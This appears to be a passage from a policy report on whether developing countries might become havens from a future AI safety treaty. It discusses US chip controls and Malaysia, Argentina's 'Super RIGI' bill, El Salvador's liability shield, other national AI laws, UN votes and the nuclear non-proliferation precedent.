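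Nvidia then went further than the law required by stopping shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand in late November, although exporters can still apply for licences. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) describes the suspension as temporary. On 1 December a senior US official, Jacob Helberg, said that only trusted partners would keep access to American technology (Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026)). The suspension also cut off supply to companies that had never served a Chinese customer.

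Governments could have protested or turned to China, but they told their companies to obey a foreign rule that they had no part in writing and that will cost them money. In the earlier formula, the punishment was large and almost certain, so hosting was no longer worthwhile. Malaysia also had a lot at stake because the United States, which made the threat, was its largest foreign investor in the first nine months of the year, at about 60 billion ringgit compared with China's 38 billion.

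However, these reactions cover only a few weeks, and most are announcements. Nobody yet knows whether Malaysian data centres will turn away Chinese tenants or help them hide their identity by using other companies' names.

The pressure also depends on Washington's priorities. The trade truce between the United States and China expires on 10 January 2027, and Garcia Herrero expects the controls to depend on the two countries' trade talks, in which China can threaten to withhold rare earths. Washington could relax the controls as part of a deal, but it could hardly relax a safety treaty without endangering itself.

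China might eventually supply chips to havens, but its chips are not good enough yet. Garcia Herrero estimates that Huawei's and Cambricon's leading chips perform 55–75% below Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. China's own developers also need all the chips it can make. Proposed treaties that deny chips to non-members would work much less well if China stayed out and had chips to spare.

### Cheaper training and published models

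Chip controls limit who can train the newest models, but older models keep getting cheaper to reproduce. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites Epoch AI research finding that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. On that trend, a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Yet a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost less than $10 million to replicate in 2026. A determined state can therefore always build "last year's model", though it will struggle to build the newest ones.

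*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) reached a similar conclusion for Brazil and Mexico. It estimated that either country could train a usable model, well short of the frontier, for $8–14 million on H100 chips or $19–32 million on the older A100. A country limited to the older chips would therefore pay a little over twice as much, which is still a small sum for a national budget. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, $10 million would pay for 2,000 H100s for about 100 days. They would draw roughly 3 megawatts, less than the 5 megawatts Kyrgyzstan already has.

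The cost of training a model of a given capability seems to fall roughly tenfold every three years. If that continued, a run that costs $1 billion in 2027 would cost about $100 million in 2030 and $10 million in 2033. A treaty that relied on controlling large clusters would then have about six years before almost any government could afford to train the same model. The trend may not hold, since a treaty that stopped frontier research might also slow the discovery of cheaper methods. But a state that couldn't host a forbidden training run when the treaty was signed might be able to host one later, and inspectors would have far more small clusters to find.

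Published weights remove even that delay, because anyone can download the finished model. The November rule that tightened chip exports also abolished an American export category for certain model weights. The Biden administration had created that category in January 2025, and the Trump administration had declined to enforce it.

Free models weaken a treaty's threat to cut countries off from its members' models, because a country that can download a capable model loses less if that happens. But they also give developers less reason to pay a haven to train something they can get for free, so havens are left competing for the most dangerous new projects and for people who want to modify published models.

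*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes letting model weights spread widely and putting the safeguards in the chips, which would check that users were complying wherever the model ran. That would suit poorer countries, most of which can't train or host frontier models and want access to them. The plan would require chip makers to build the monitoring into new hardware, and developers could avoid it by using the millions of chips already sold without it.

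## Argentina and El Salvador: light rules offered on purpose

Malaysia rented computing power to Chinese companies through a gap in American law. Argentina and El Salvador have gone further by advertising light regulation to attract AI companies. They are the closest existing examples of the AI havens that people fear, so it matters whether any companies have accepted their offers.

### Milei's invitation

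On 4 June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, a self-described anarcho-capitalist, published an article in the Financial Times with his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger. They wanted Buenos Aires to become for AI what Amsterdam was for sailing ships when the Dutch East India Company introduced limited liability. They promised to keep AI "unregulated", according to Buenos Aires Times' *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina* (2026). They also proposed the "non-human corporation", a company run entirely by robots or AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision). The offer also included lower taxes and the freedom to choose which jurisdiction's law applies, according to the columnist Agustino Fontevecchia in Buenos Aires Times' *A robot oasis and billionaire’s playground in Argentina?* (2026).

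"Unregulated" overstates the first promise, which was that Milei would not write new rules for AI. Argentina's ordinary laws on fraud, negligence and privacy still apply to AI companies. Its data-protection act of 2000 also helps business, because the EU considers it strong enough to let companies send Europeans' personal data to Argentina without special safeguards. Milei made the promise in a newspaper article, which can't bind whoever wins the 2027 presidential election.

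Sturzenegger took the company proposal to a Senate committee on 24 June. Convergencia Latina's *Lower house approves Super RIGI bill in first vote* (2026) describes two new types of company. Software or robots would manage the first, and AI would manage the second, which could hire people for particular tasks. "Will this work? We don't know," Sturzenegger told the senators, but he thought it was worth trying.

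The main risk is that victims may not be compensated when something goes wrong. Suppose a company with $10,000 in the bank uses an AI agent that causes $5 million of damage. Limited liability protects the shareholders, so the victims can take the $10,000 and then sue any human director who was careless. If the company has no human directors, the victims can recover only the $10,000 unless the law makes somebody else responsible.

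Maximiliano Firtman, an Argentine programmer whom Fontevecchia cites, argues that AI agents have no will of their own, so such companies would mainly hide the people behind them. He also found the bill unclear about disclosing a company's ultimate owners. An anonymous company that no human appears to run would suit the developer described earlier, who wants a company name for a month, long enough to release a dangerous model and disappear.

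### The "Super RIGI"

The tax offer is in a separate bill, which the government sent to Congress in May. It builds on the RIGI, a 2024 scheme of incentives for large investments, and covers industries that Argentina doesn't yet have or has only on a trial scale, including AI, data centres, semiconductors and electric vehicles. *Súper RIGI* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, gives the proposed terms.

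| | Ordinary rules | Original RIGI | "Super RIGI" bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum investment | None | $200 million | $1 billion |
| Share of the minimum due within two years | None | 40% | 20% |
| Tax on profits | 35% | 25% | 15% |
| Employer's social security contribution | 20.4–26.4% | 20.4–26.4% | 10% for new jobs |
| Year from which exporters may keep all their foreign currency | – | Fourth | Third |

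A data centre making $100 million a year in profit would owe $15 million in profit tax instead of $35 million. Its equipment would enter the country free of import duty, and any province that wanted the project would have to cap its tax on sales at 0.5%.

The 15% rate matches the global minimum tax, but other deductions could reduce a project's effective rate below 15%. The bill therefore withdraws the tax break to the extent that another country would collect the forgone revenue through a top-up tax. This clause should matter little to the American technology companies Milei is courting, because American groups are exempt from other countries' top-up taxes.

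Argentina has a history of currency controls and defaults, so investors have good reason to doubt its promises. The bill freezes tax, customs, social security and currency rules for each project for 30 years. It also lets investors take disputes to arbitrators abroad, none of whom may be Argentine. Liberia's ship registry solved the same credibility problem by operating from the United States.

That protection could make it harder for Argentina to join a strict AI treaty later. The 30-year freeze doesn't cover safety rules, but the bill would also let projects operate without interruption unless a court orders otherwise. La Nación (2026) reports that the bill treats investors' rights as protected under international treaties, which could let investors bring claims when regulation changes. If Argentina joined a treaty in 2032 that required it to close a $1 billion data centre, the owner could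 demand compensation. Arbitrators often allow governments to regulate for public safety, so they might reject the claim, but a finance minister would still have to consider the risk.

### A bill still waiting in December

The lower house passed the bill on 24 June by 130 votes to 106, with seven abstentions. Its committees had already added a requirement that projects place at least 20% of their contracts with local suppliers, benefits for research, and a public register of approved projects.

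The Senate has been harder for Milei, whose party holds 20 seats there and needs 37 votes. Perfil's *Aliados del Gobierno trabaron el dictamen del Súper RIGI y piden cambios* (2026) reports that on 2 September four allied senators refused to sign the committee report and asked for more protection for Argentine industry. The government had hoped for a Senate vote on 10 September. According to M24Digital's *Super-RIGI* (2026), it accepted a minimum share for local suppliers and a requirement that large data centres have their own electrical substations, but still lacked the signatures it needed.

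On 30 November Milei put the bill on the agenda for a special session of Congress in December (Perfil's *Milei convocó a sesiones extraordinarias en el Congreso*, 2026). As of 4 December it was still before the Senate. The Senate's version differs from the one the lower house passed, so the lower house must approve it again and has listed it for 17 December (Balza, *Diputados sesionará dos veces a mediados de diciembre*, 2026). That day's agenda also includes a strategic alliance agreement with the United States.

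Argentine critics have concentrated on money and local effects. IPyPP (2026), a policy institute, complains that the bill gives up tax and pension revenue without requiring enough jobs or local suppliers in return. Fundar (2026), a think tank, expects the companies that benefit to keep lobbying for longer privileges. Universidad Austral's *Mega AI data centers* (2026) notes that the bill sets no environmental requirements, unlike schemes elsewhere in the region. Some critics also worry about the technology. AAdeAA (2026), a group of environmental lawyers, devotes part of its position paper to risks from data centres and AI, and Fontevecchia warns that Argentina could become a testing ground for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. But the changes the government conceded in September concerned suppliers and electricity, which is what one would expect if people near a data centre can't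 see what its computers are training.

### El Salvador's AI law

In 2023 El Salvador, a country of about six million people, passed a law exempting companies in software, AI and hardware manufacturing from income tax, municipal taxes and import duties for 15 years. The exemption costs the government very little because the country is small and has few technology companies, as Kanbur and Keen's model of tax competition predicts. In February 2025 the legislature, which President Nayib Bukele's party controls, passed a law to promote AI.

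Under that law, a developer is not liable for other people's misuse of its AI system or for how people use it outside El Salvador. The law also protects experimental research, and it overrides conflicting parts of the data-protection law that El Salvador had passed only three months earlier.

Removing liability can remove a developer's financial reason to be careful. Suppose a developer publishes a model that has a 2% chance each year of helping criminals cause $500 million of damage, and courts would make the developer pay half. The developer's expected liability is $5 million a year. Safety work that halves the risk would cost $1 million a year and save the developer $2.5 million. If the developer weren't liable for other people's misuse, the same work would still cost $1 million but save it nothing.

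The law protects developers less than it appears to, because El Salvador can't bind foreign courts. If criminals used a developer's model against a Spanish hospital, the hospital could sue the developer in Spain and, if it won, seize anything the developer owned there. European data rules would also apply to a developer with European customers. The law therefore best protects developers whose staff and money are all in El Salvador, or who can't be found.

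Argentina's "Super RIGI" bill and El Salvador's law pose different dangers. Few companies could spend the $1 billion the bill requires, and a data centre of that size is hard to hide. El Salvador's law removes much of the legal risk from publishing and modifying models, and a small state with weak infrastructure could realistically host that work.

The law created a national AI agency to promote the industry, but the government's best-known projects since then have brought foreign AI to Salvadorans. It launched a health app with Google in November 2025. A month later Elon Musk's company xAI agreed to supply its chatbot, Grok, to more than 5,000 state schools. El Salvador is the customer in both deals, and neither depends on lax safety rules.

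### Few companies have moved

No leading AI developer is known to have moved its headquarters or frontier training to either country. El Salvador's most prominent arrival is Tether, which issues the most widely used dollar-backed cryptocurrency. Tether announced its move in January 2025, before the AI law existed, after obtaining a licence under El Salvador's cryptocurrency rules. It moved because those rules gave it official approval. Google opened an office in San Salvador in 2024, after the tax exemption, but it had also signed a seven-year agreement with the government, so the exemption may not have influenced its decision.

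Argentina's largest AI announcement is OpenAI's $25 billion data-centre complex in Patagonia, which began with a letter of intent in October 2025. Eight months later, Fontevecchia still called it a "supposed" deal. DLA Piper's list of RIGI applications up to May 2026 includes dozens of approved or pending projects, among them copper and lithium mines, oil fields, pipelines and wind farms, but no data centre. It also includes two large projects that companies had announced without applying, both in oil or gas.

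The original RIGI already offered technology companies low taxes and a 30-year guarantee, so this is some evidence that such terms aren't enough. Mining companies came because the copper is in Argentina, while a data centre can go almost anywhere. But Fundar warns that the new bill may lead companies to delay investments they would have made anyway, and a developer expecting to pay 15% has good reason not to apply at 25%. The evidence will be clearer a year or two after the bill passes, if it does.

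Announced sums are a poor guide to actual investment. Argentina's economy minister, Luis Caputo, has spoken of $140 billion in RIGI investment, but the government had approved about $30 billion by May 2026. By March, the scheme had brought in a net $762 million of foreign currency, about 2.5% of the approved total. That share should rise, since mines and gas terminals take years to build, but governments can announce data centres long before anyone has paid for them.

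Peter Thiel, the American technology investor, has moved his family to Buenos Aires and bought a mansion there. Fontevecchia says the very rich are drawn to Argentina by cheap property, safety and distance from a possible nuclear war, none of which depends on AI law.

The poor response also fits the earlier argument that lax rules give a country little advantage while rules elsewhere are weak. A strict treaty could change that, and El Salvador's law would already be in place.

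### Ideology, dollars and lost factories

In Argentina the clearest motive is ideology. In June 2023, under the previous president, the government published recommendations for trustworthy AI. A year later the country had a new president, Javier Milei, but much the same debts and long industrial decline. Fontevecchia connects the AI policy to Milei's wider belief that wealth spreads once the state gets out of the way, a belief Milei also expressed in a defence of monopolies written with an adviser.

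Argentina also needs dollars. It owes the IMF more than any other country does, and on the day the lower house passed the "Super RIGI", Congress approved a settlement with creditors who had held out against earlier debt deals (Cámara de Diputados' *Diputados le dio media sanción al “Súper RIGI”*, 2026). The government's explanation of the bill, published by the Cámara de Diputados, lists investment, exports and jobs among the bill's aims. IPyPP points out that letting companies keep their export earnings undermines the promise that the bill will bring in dollars. The government could reply that nobody will invest without that right, because earlier governments trapped companies' money in the country.

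There is less evidence that lost factory jobs drove either offer. Caputo says the scheme will attract industries Argentina lacks, which could be a response to industrial decline. But senators held up the bill because they wanted protection for Argentina's existing manufacturers.

Bukele's AI law follows his earlier attempts to attract technology money through unusual laws. In 2021 El Salvador became the first country to make bitcoin legal tender, and Bukele promoted the law around the world. In January 2025 the country dropped the requirement that businesses accept bitcoin to meet the IMF's conditions for a $1.4 billion loan. Bukele might also weaken the AI law if the IMF or the United States made that a condition of something he needed more.

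Neither government charges AI companies for permission, and both also cut their taxes. They hope this will attract investment, whereas under the simplest theory of AI havens they would sell the permission. A government that wants rent or investment can be paid to join a treaty. Milei says regulation itself is the mistake, so money alone might not persuade him, but an election could replace him with someone who disagrees.

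### Neither offer breaks an AI rule in force

The UN's resolutions on AI place no obligations on states, so Argentina and El Salvador haven't defected from them. The global minimum tax doesn't forbid low rates. Milei's refusal to regulate is close to President Trump's position.

Privacy and human rights treaties place some limits on both countries. Argentina is bound by an older Council of Europe convention on personal data, so it could not exempt AI companies from privacy law altogether. Both countries have also ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, which protects privacy and the right to go to court. If an AI company misused a Salvadoran's data and the AI law left that person without a remedy, they could in principle bring a case under that convention. El Salvador would also have trouble reconciling its liability shield with the Council of Europe's new AI convention, which requires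 effective remedies when AI systems violate human rights.

Argentina's bill sets a 20% minimum for local suppliers, and its critics wanted that provision strengthened. It may be the part of the bill most likely to break an international rule. World Trade Organization rules generally forbid governments to make benefits conditional on buying local goods, and the minimum could amount to such a condition.

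## What other developing countries have legislated, signed and voted for

Argentina and El Salvador are unusual in making freedom from AI rules their selling point. None of the eight developing countries in the table below has done this, although they differ widely in size, income and politics. Most of them still compete for AI investment, with tax breaks, cheap computing power or regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision.

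| Country | AI law or policy | Main limits on companies | Main offers to companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Law, in force since March 2026 | Banned uses; checks on high-risk systems | Top-rate incentives, a state fund, a sandbox |
| Kazakhstan | Law, in force since January 2026 | Seven banned functions; labels on AI-made content | State support, shared computing power |
| Brazil | Bill, waiting in the lower house | Data-protection law; rules for medicine and telecoms | Data-centre programme, a sandbox |
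| India | Guidelines, 2025 | Data-protection and internet law | Tax holiday for foreign cloud companies that use Indian data centres |
| Indonesia | Strategy, 2020 | Data-protection and internet law | General tax incentives |
| Kenya | Strategy, 2025 | Data-protection and labour law | General tax incentives |
| Nigeria | Strategy, drafted in 2024 | Data-protection and consumer law | General tax incentives |
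| Rwanda | Policy, 2023 | Data-protection law | General tax incentives |

### Vietnam and Kazakhstan regulate products, not training

Vietnam's parliament passed its AI law in December 2025 with 429 of 434 votes (VnExpress, *National Assembly passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The law took effect in March 2026, making Vietnam the first country in South-East Asia with a comprehensive AI law in force, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026).

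*Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (VGP, 2026), the government's translation of the law, sets out three levels of risk. The company that puts a system on the market classifies it, and must notify the science ministry if the risk is medium or high. A high-risk system has to pass an assessment before anyone uses it. A registered outside body assesses some types, and the company may assess the rest itself. The government's list of high-risk systems has 46 entries (Viet Nam News, *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems*, 2026). After a serious incident, officials can order a company to suspend or recall its system. These rules also apply to foreign companies.

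Vietnam's law would do little about a dangerous training run. Its assessments apply when a company puts a system into use, so they would seem not to cover a model trained in Vietnam and released only abroad. Companies don't have to show officials their source code, detailed algorithms or model weights, which inspectors under a strict treaty might well need to see. The law's rules on risk don't mention catastrophe or loss of human control, and systems built solely for defence or national security are exempt.

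Vietnam also wants its own AI industry. AI companies get the highest incentives available under its investment and technology laws, small firms get vouchers for computing power, and a company that does well in the sandbox may be exempted from some legal duties. Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (2026) describes legal protection for Vietnamese generative AI during testing. Unlike El Salvador's liability shield, that protection applies to supervised trials.

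Kazakhstan's law *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect on 18 January 2026. *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, 2026) describes it as the first of its kind in the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc led by Russia. The law bans systems with any of seven functions, including manipulating people, scoring them by their social behaviour and reading their emotions without consent. It bans creating such systems on Kazakh territory as well as operating them, so a developer couldn't legally build one there for export. A treaty against AI havens would need its members to pass bans that also cover creation.

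The law's definition of high risk would miss some of the worst dangers. A system counts as high-risk if its "disruption or termination" could cause an emergency or serious harm to the economy, defence or people's lives. This covers software that runs a power grid, because its failure would cause blackouts, but it might not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because that danger comes from the model working well. The law has a category for systems whose decisions no human can correct or cancel, which comes close to what AI safety researchers mean by loss of control. The law doesn't ban these systems and leaves the rules for them to other legislation.

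Treaties that Kazakhstan has ratified take precedence over its AI law. If the country joined a strict AI treaty, the treaty's rules would override weaker domestic ones, at least on paper.

The fines in Kazakhstan and Vietnam are tiny. In Kazakhstan, a person who fails to label AI-made content owes 64,875 tenge, according to Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence*. The scale given by the Kazakh site ismet.kz implies a fine of 432,500 tenge, or less than $1,000, for a large company. In Vietnam, the top fine for violations in the digital technology industry from 22 December is 200 million dong, or under $8,000, according to Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026). Fines this small wouldn't trouble a large developer, but suspension would, and both countries allow for it.

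Both laws resemble the EU AI Act in setting levels of risk and banning some uses, but neither has an equivalent of the Act's extra duties for the largest general-purpose models. The omission is understandable in a country with no frontier developer, but it means that a foreign company bringing a frontier project to either country would face few rules written for it. Kazakhstan, which hopes to sell computing power from Ekibastuz to foreigners, could become a haven for such projects without changing its law, as Mexico did for battery recyclers.

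### Countries that rely on older laws

Brazil's Senate unanimously approved a general AI bill in December 2024. The lower house planned to vote on it on 27 May 2026, but political deadlock and the election calendar prevented the vote, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). In July the vote was postponed until after the elections, leaving what Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) calls a legal limbo. The bill was still in the lower house in early November, when *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) described its requirement that AI developers pay copyright holders. The Senate's text also sets duties for general-purpose systems that pose a systemic risk, and it ties that risk mainly to fundamental rights.

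Brazilian regulators have written rules for their own fields. Since August, the medical council has barred AI systems from giving patients a diagnosis directly. The telecoms regulator holds operators to eight principles for using AI, and the data-protection authority is supervising three companies in a sandbox. *Brazil Advances AI Consumer Protection Rules With Real Teeth* (Mann, 2026) reports that lawmakers have also advanced a consumer bill that would require companies to disclose their use of AI, check for bias and let people ask for a human review.

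Brazil wants data centres too. *Consensus emerges on AI governance as Brazil closes the year* (Baumert, 2025) describes a national strategy that combines two AI bills with Redata, a programme of incentives for data infrastructure. But in early December the lower house approved a competition bill whose special rules could apply to five American technology giants, including Microsoft and Google's owner, Alphabet, according to *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (The Rio Times, 2026). A country trying to become an AI haven would be unlikely to antagonise those companies. Brazil lacks an AI law because its politicians haven't agreed on one, and nobody is charging companies to operate without it.

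In March 2024 India briefly went further than most rich countries when its technology ministry told large platforms to get government approval before launching untested AI tools. The ministry dropped the requirement within weeks, after companies objected. *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (Tony Blair Institute, 2025) presents the reversal as a move to avoid stifling innovation. India's November 2025 guidelines list loss of control among the risks of AI but rely on existing law and voluntary measures. The 2026 budget gave foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell abroad from Indian data centres.

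Nigeria and Kenya have used general laws against technology companies. In July 2024 Nigeria's consumer protection commission fined Meta $220 million over its handling of Nigerians' data, and a tribunal upheld the fine in 2025. Kenyan courts allowed former Facebook content moderators to pursue a $1.6 billion lawsuit over their treatment. Both cases show that institutions in fairly poor countries will take on some of the world's richest companies, though neither case was about AI safety.

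Six of the eight countries (all except Vietnam and Kazakhstan) signed the Bletchley declaration, which warns of catastrophic harm from AI, so their governments have heard of the danger. Kenya was also the only developing country among the founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes, formed in 2024. None of the laws described above limits how powerful a model a company may train, but American federal law doesn't either.

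### Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok first

In early January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, to turn photographs of real women, and sometimes children, into sexual images. On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Its digital minister, Meutya Hafid, called sexual deepfakes made without consent a serious violation of human rights. Malaysia blocked it the next day. Its communications regulator had already sent notices to X and to xAI, Grok's developer, and judged that their replies relied too much on users reporting abuse.

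Britain's regulator opened an investigation on 12 January and the European Commission opened one on 26 January, and both left Grok available while they investigated. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X promised stronger safeguards. A month before the blocks, El Salvador had agreed to put Grok in its state schools.

These were real decisions against a powerful foreign company, so they count for more than a speech at the UN. They are weaker evidence about frontier AI. The victims were local and could complain, as with toxic waste but not with a dangerous training run. A government can also block a website by ordering internet providers to do it, without studying the model, and users could get around the block with a VPN.

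### The African Union's strategy

The African Union adopted its non-binding Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy in July 2024. According to the Tony Blair Institute's summary, governance is one of 15 areas for action. The strategy urges governments to update their data protection and intellectual property laws, assess the ethical effects of AI systems and write risk-based national rules.

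Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, reads the strategy together with older African instruments on data, cybersecurity and free expression, and sees its value in letting African governments settle shared priorities before a global negotiation reaches its final stages. This could matter a good deal for an AI treaty, because a government that has argued for a rule through the African Union would find it more awkward to sell exemptions later. African states have taken a joint position before, when they demanded a ban on waste imports.

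The Union has been slower with binding law. Its convention on cybersecurity and personal data, adopted in 2014, took nine years to get the 15 ratifications required for it to enter into force. By then, most of the Union's 55 members still hadn't ratified it.

### The vote on the UN panel

The General Assembly created the UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025 without a vote. Speaking for the Group of 77 and China, Iraq asked for "full inclusion of developing countries", fair access to AI, help in building expertise and respect for sovereignty (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*).

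In February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on appointing the panel's forty members. Its delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's powers, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 members didn't vote. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that a vote had been held.

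Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, whom its delegate linked to a state-owned bank. The UN's account includes no reason for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention. Paraguay's government is one of Washington's closest allies in Latin America, which is enough to explain its vote, although its spare hydroelectric power and wish to host data centres might raise suspicion that it wants to become a haven from AI rules.

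Argentina must have voted yes or not voted, since it is not among the countries that voted no or abstained. El Salvador's delegate, as a co-chair of the Dialogue, welcomed the appointments a year after her country passed a law shielding AI developers from liability.

A yes vote therefore reveals very little about whether a country would obey a strict treaty. Suppose that one government in ten would become a haven if a treaty made that profitable. Suppose also that 95% of the other governments vote for a harmless panel, and so do 90% of the would-be havens, because voting yes costs them nothing. (The figures are invented.) Among governments that vote yes, the share of would-be havens is:

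> (0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 9.5%

The vote lowers the estimate from 10% to 9.5%. It would be stronger evidence if the panel could inspect data centres, because a country hoping to become a haven would then have a reason to vote no.

### Who signed in Paris and New Delhi

About 60 countries signed the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, including Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The best-known refusals came from the United States and Britain. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, used the summit to warn against excessive regulation, while Britain complained that the statement was too vague about governance and said too little about national security.

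A year later more than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, including China and, this time, the United States and Britain. The text was voluntary and dealt mostly with spreading the benefits of AI. The US government was no more supportive of international rules than before, as President Trump made clear in Shenzhen in November. Its signature would make it look more cooperative in 2026 than in 2025, which is a good reason not to judge poorer countries' cooperation by their signatures either.

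### Access before safety

Chatham House, a London research institute, argues that many countries in the global South put access to AI infrastructure, data and computing power ahead of writing their own rules. Most of these countries have no frontier AI and depend on technology from the United States or China. Chatham House argues that worry about losing access also makes middle powers less keen on strict governance.

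The Group of 77's two statements fit this view. In them, the group asks for inclusion, expertise and fair access, and proposes no limits on dangerous models. But both statements were about UN bodies that can't forbid anything, so the group had no proposed ban to support or oppose. Vietnam and Kazakhstan have also written their own rules while seeking investment, which suggests that governments don't always think they have to choose between regulation and investment.

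A government may also want access to AI without wanting to host what others forbid. If it needs foreign models and chips, it has a reason to obey whoever supplies them, as Malaysia did in November. That reason weakens as the number of suppliers grows. Dhanani's *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (2026) describes China, India and the Gulf states expanding what they offer, so a country cut off by one supplier may find another. Rich governments have similar priorities. Chatham House describes the EU shifting from safety towards competitiveness, and Britain putting American investment ahead of the AI regulation its government had promised.

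The Tony Blair Institute counts 118 countries that take part in none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, because they don't belong to the organisations that run them. Only seven countries, all rich, take part in all seven. Countries that were never asked to join haven't defected by staying out, but they may feel little loyalty to rules that these initiatives later present to the world.

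### Too varied to act as a bloc

Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, sort developing countries by what they can do and what they want from AI governance. Most African Union members put development first. South-East Asian states try to balance outside rules against their own needs. India, Brazil and the Gulf monarchies want to write rules themselves. Pacific and Caribbean island states mostly work through larger organisations and borrow their templates.

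Cai and Guan conclude that the global South is unlikely to become a "third pole" soon. They expect looser cooperation on subjects such as affordable computing power, openly available models and data in local languages. Their conclusion is fairly persuasive coming from a Chinese university, since China likes to present itself as speaking alongside a united developing world.

Poorer countries are therefore unlikely to leave an AI treaty in large numbers, but they are also unlikely to unite against any one of them that sells exemptions. The island states are a particular concern because they are small enough for income from selling exemptions to transform their budgets, and they already take their rules from templates. One of them could quickly adopt a model AI law, as tax havens signed model treaties, without having anyone to enforce it.

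### Unable or unwilling

Cai and Guan write that getting developing countries to sign is easy. They think it matters more whether those countries can evaluate models, regulate what their governments buy and get computing power. They put the number of data centres at about 260 in all of Africa and more than 4,400 in the United States. The Tony Blair Institute says regulators are short of specialists, partly because trained people emigrate. By March 2024, only seven African countries had drafted a national AI strategy.

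A rough calculation shows how this affects a law like Vietnam's. Suppose a ministry has ten people able to assess an AI system, and each assessment takes two of them a month, so they can do 60 a year. If companies have 600 high-risk systems in use, the ministry can check each one about once a decade and has to rely on what the companies tell it in between. Kazakhstan avoids much of this work by requiring audits only for high-risk systems whose owners want them on an official list of trusted systems.

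Rich countries have the same problem on a larger scale, so if weak enforcement counted as defection, nearly every government would be defecting. Chatham House points out that the £100 million Britain committed to its AI safety institute over two years is less than the big AI companies spend in a week.

Offering help is one way for other governments to tell whether a country can't enforce the rules or doesn't want to. A ministry with too few inspectors should welcome foreign ones, or money to train its own, while a ministry taking a developer's money will find excuses to refuse inspectors. Malaysia asked Washington to name the companies importing Nvidia chips, which looks more like a sign that it lacked records than that it didn't want to know. The test isn't perfect, since a government may refuse foreign inspectors out of pride or fear of espionage, and a corrupt one may accept the money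 and train nobody.

Nigeria was able to fine Meta, and Indonesia was able to cut off Grok within days, so neither could plausibly claim to be unable to fine a company or block a service if a treaty asked it to. Either could more plausibly say that it had no way of knowing whether a model in a local data centre could deceive its testers. Treaty writers could allow for this by asking poorer members to do what they demonstrably can, such as keeping a register of large data centres or shutting one down on request, and leaving the testing of models to an international team.

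## What would be offered for joining: the nuclear bargain and proposals for AI

A strict AI treaty would have to give poorer countries a reason to join. The closest precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and has 191 members, most of them developing countries. All but five have promised never to own nuclear weapons. Several proposals for AI borrow from the NPT, usually by offering members technology that outsiders can't get.

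### What the nuclear treaty exchanges

The five exceptions are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested nuclear weapons before 1967. They may keep their weapons but must not help anyone else get them, and they promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from reactors to bombs. In return, the treaty recognizes their right to civil nuclear technology, and members that have the technology promise to help.

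That help is modest. The IAEA's technical cooperation fund, which pays for work such as cancer treatment and crop research, aims to raise a little over €90 million a year for about 150 countries, or roughly €600,000 each. No government that badly wanted a bomb would give it up for that amount. Countries can also get the money without joining the NPT. India and Pakistan never signed it but are eligible as members of the IAEA.

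Most developing countries probably joined the nuclear treaty because they gave up little by doing so. They had no bomb programme to abandon, and each was safer if its neighbours promised not to start one. A small state with an offer from an AI developer would give up more by joining an AI treaty, because it would have to turn down the developer's money.

A few countries made a real sacrifice by joining, but aid had little to do with their decisions. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining in 1991. Argentina and Brazil refused to join for decades because they considered the treaty discriminatory. Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, after they had ended their nuclear rivalry and agreed to inspect each other's plants.

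### Who stayed out, and who left

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. India had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb two years later. The treaty let China keep its bombs and would have barred India from building any. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Pakistan refused to sign unless India did. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. All three countries acted mainly out of fear of their enemies, not for money.

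North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and left in 2003, after the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium and stopped sending it fuel. It tested a bomb in 2006. UN sanctions have cost it a great deal but have not made it disarm.

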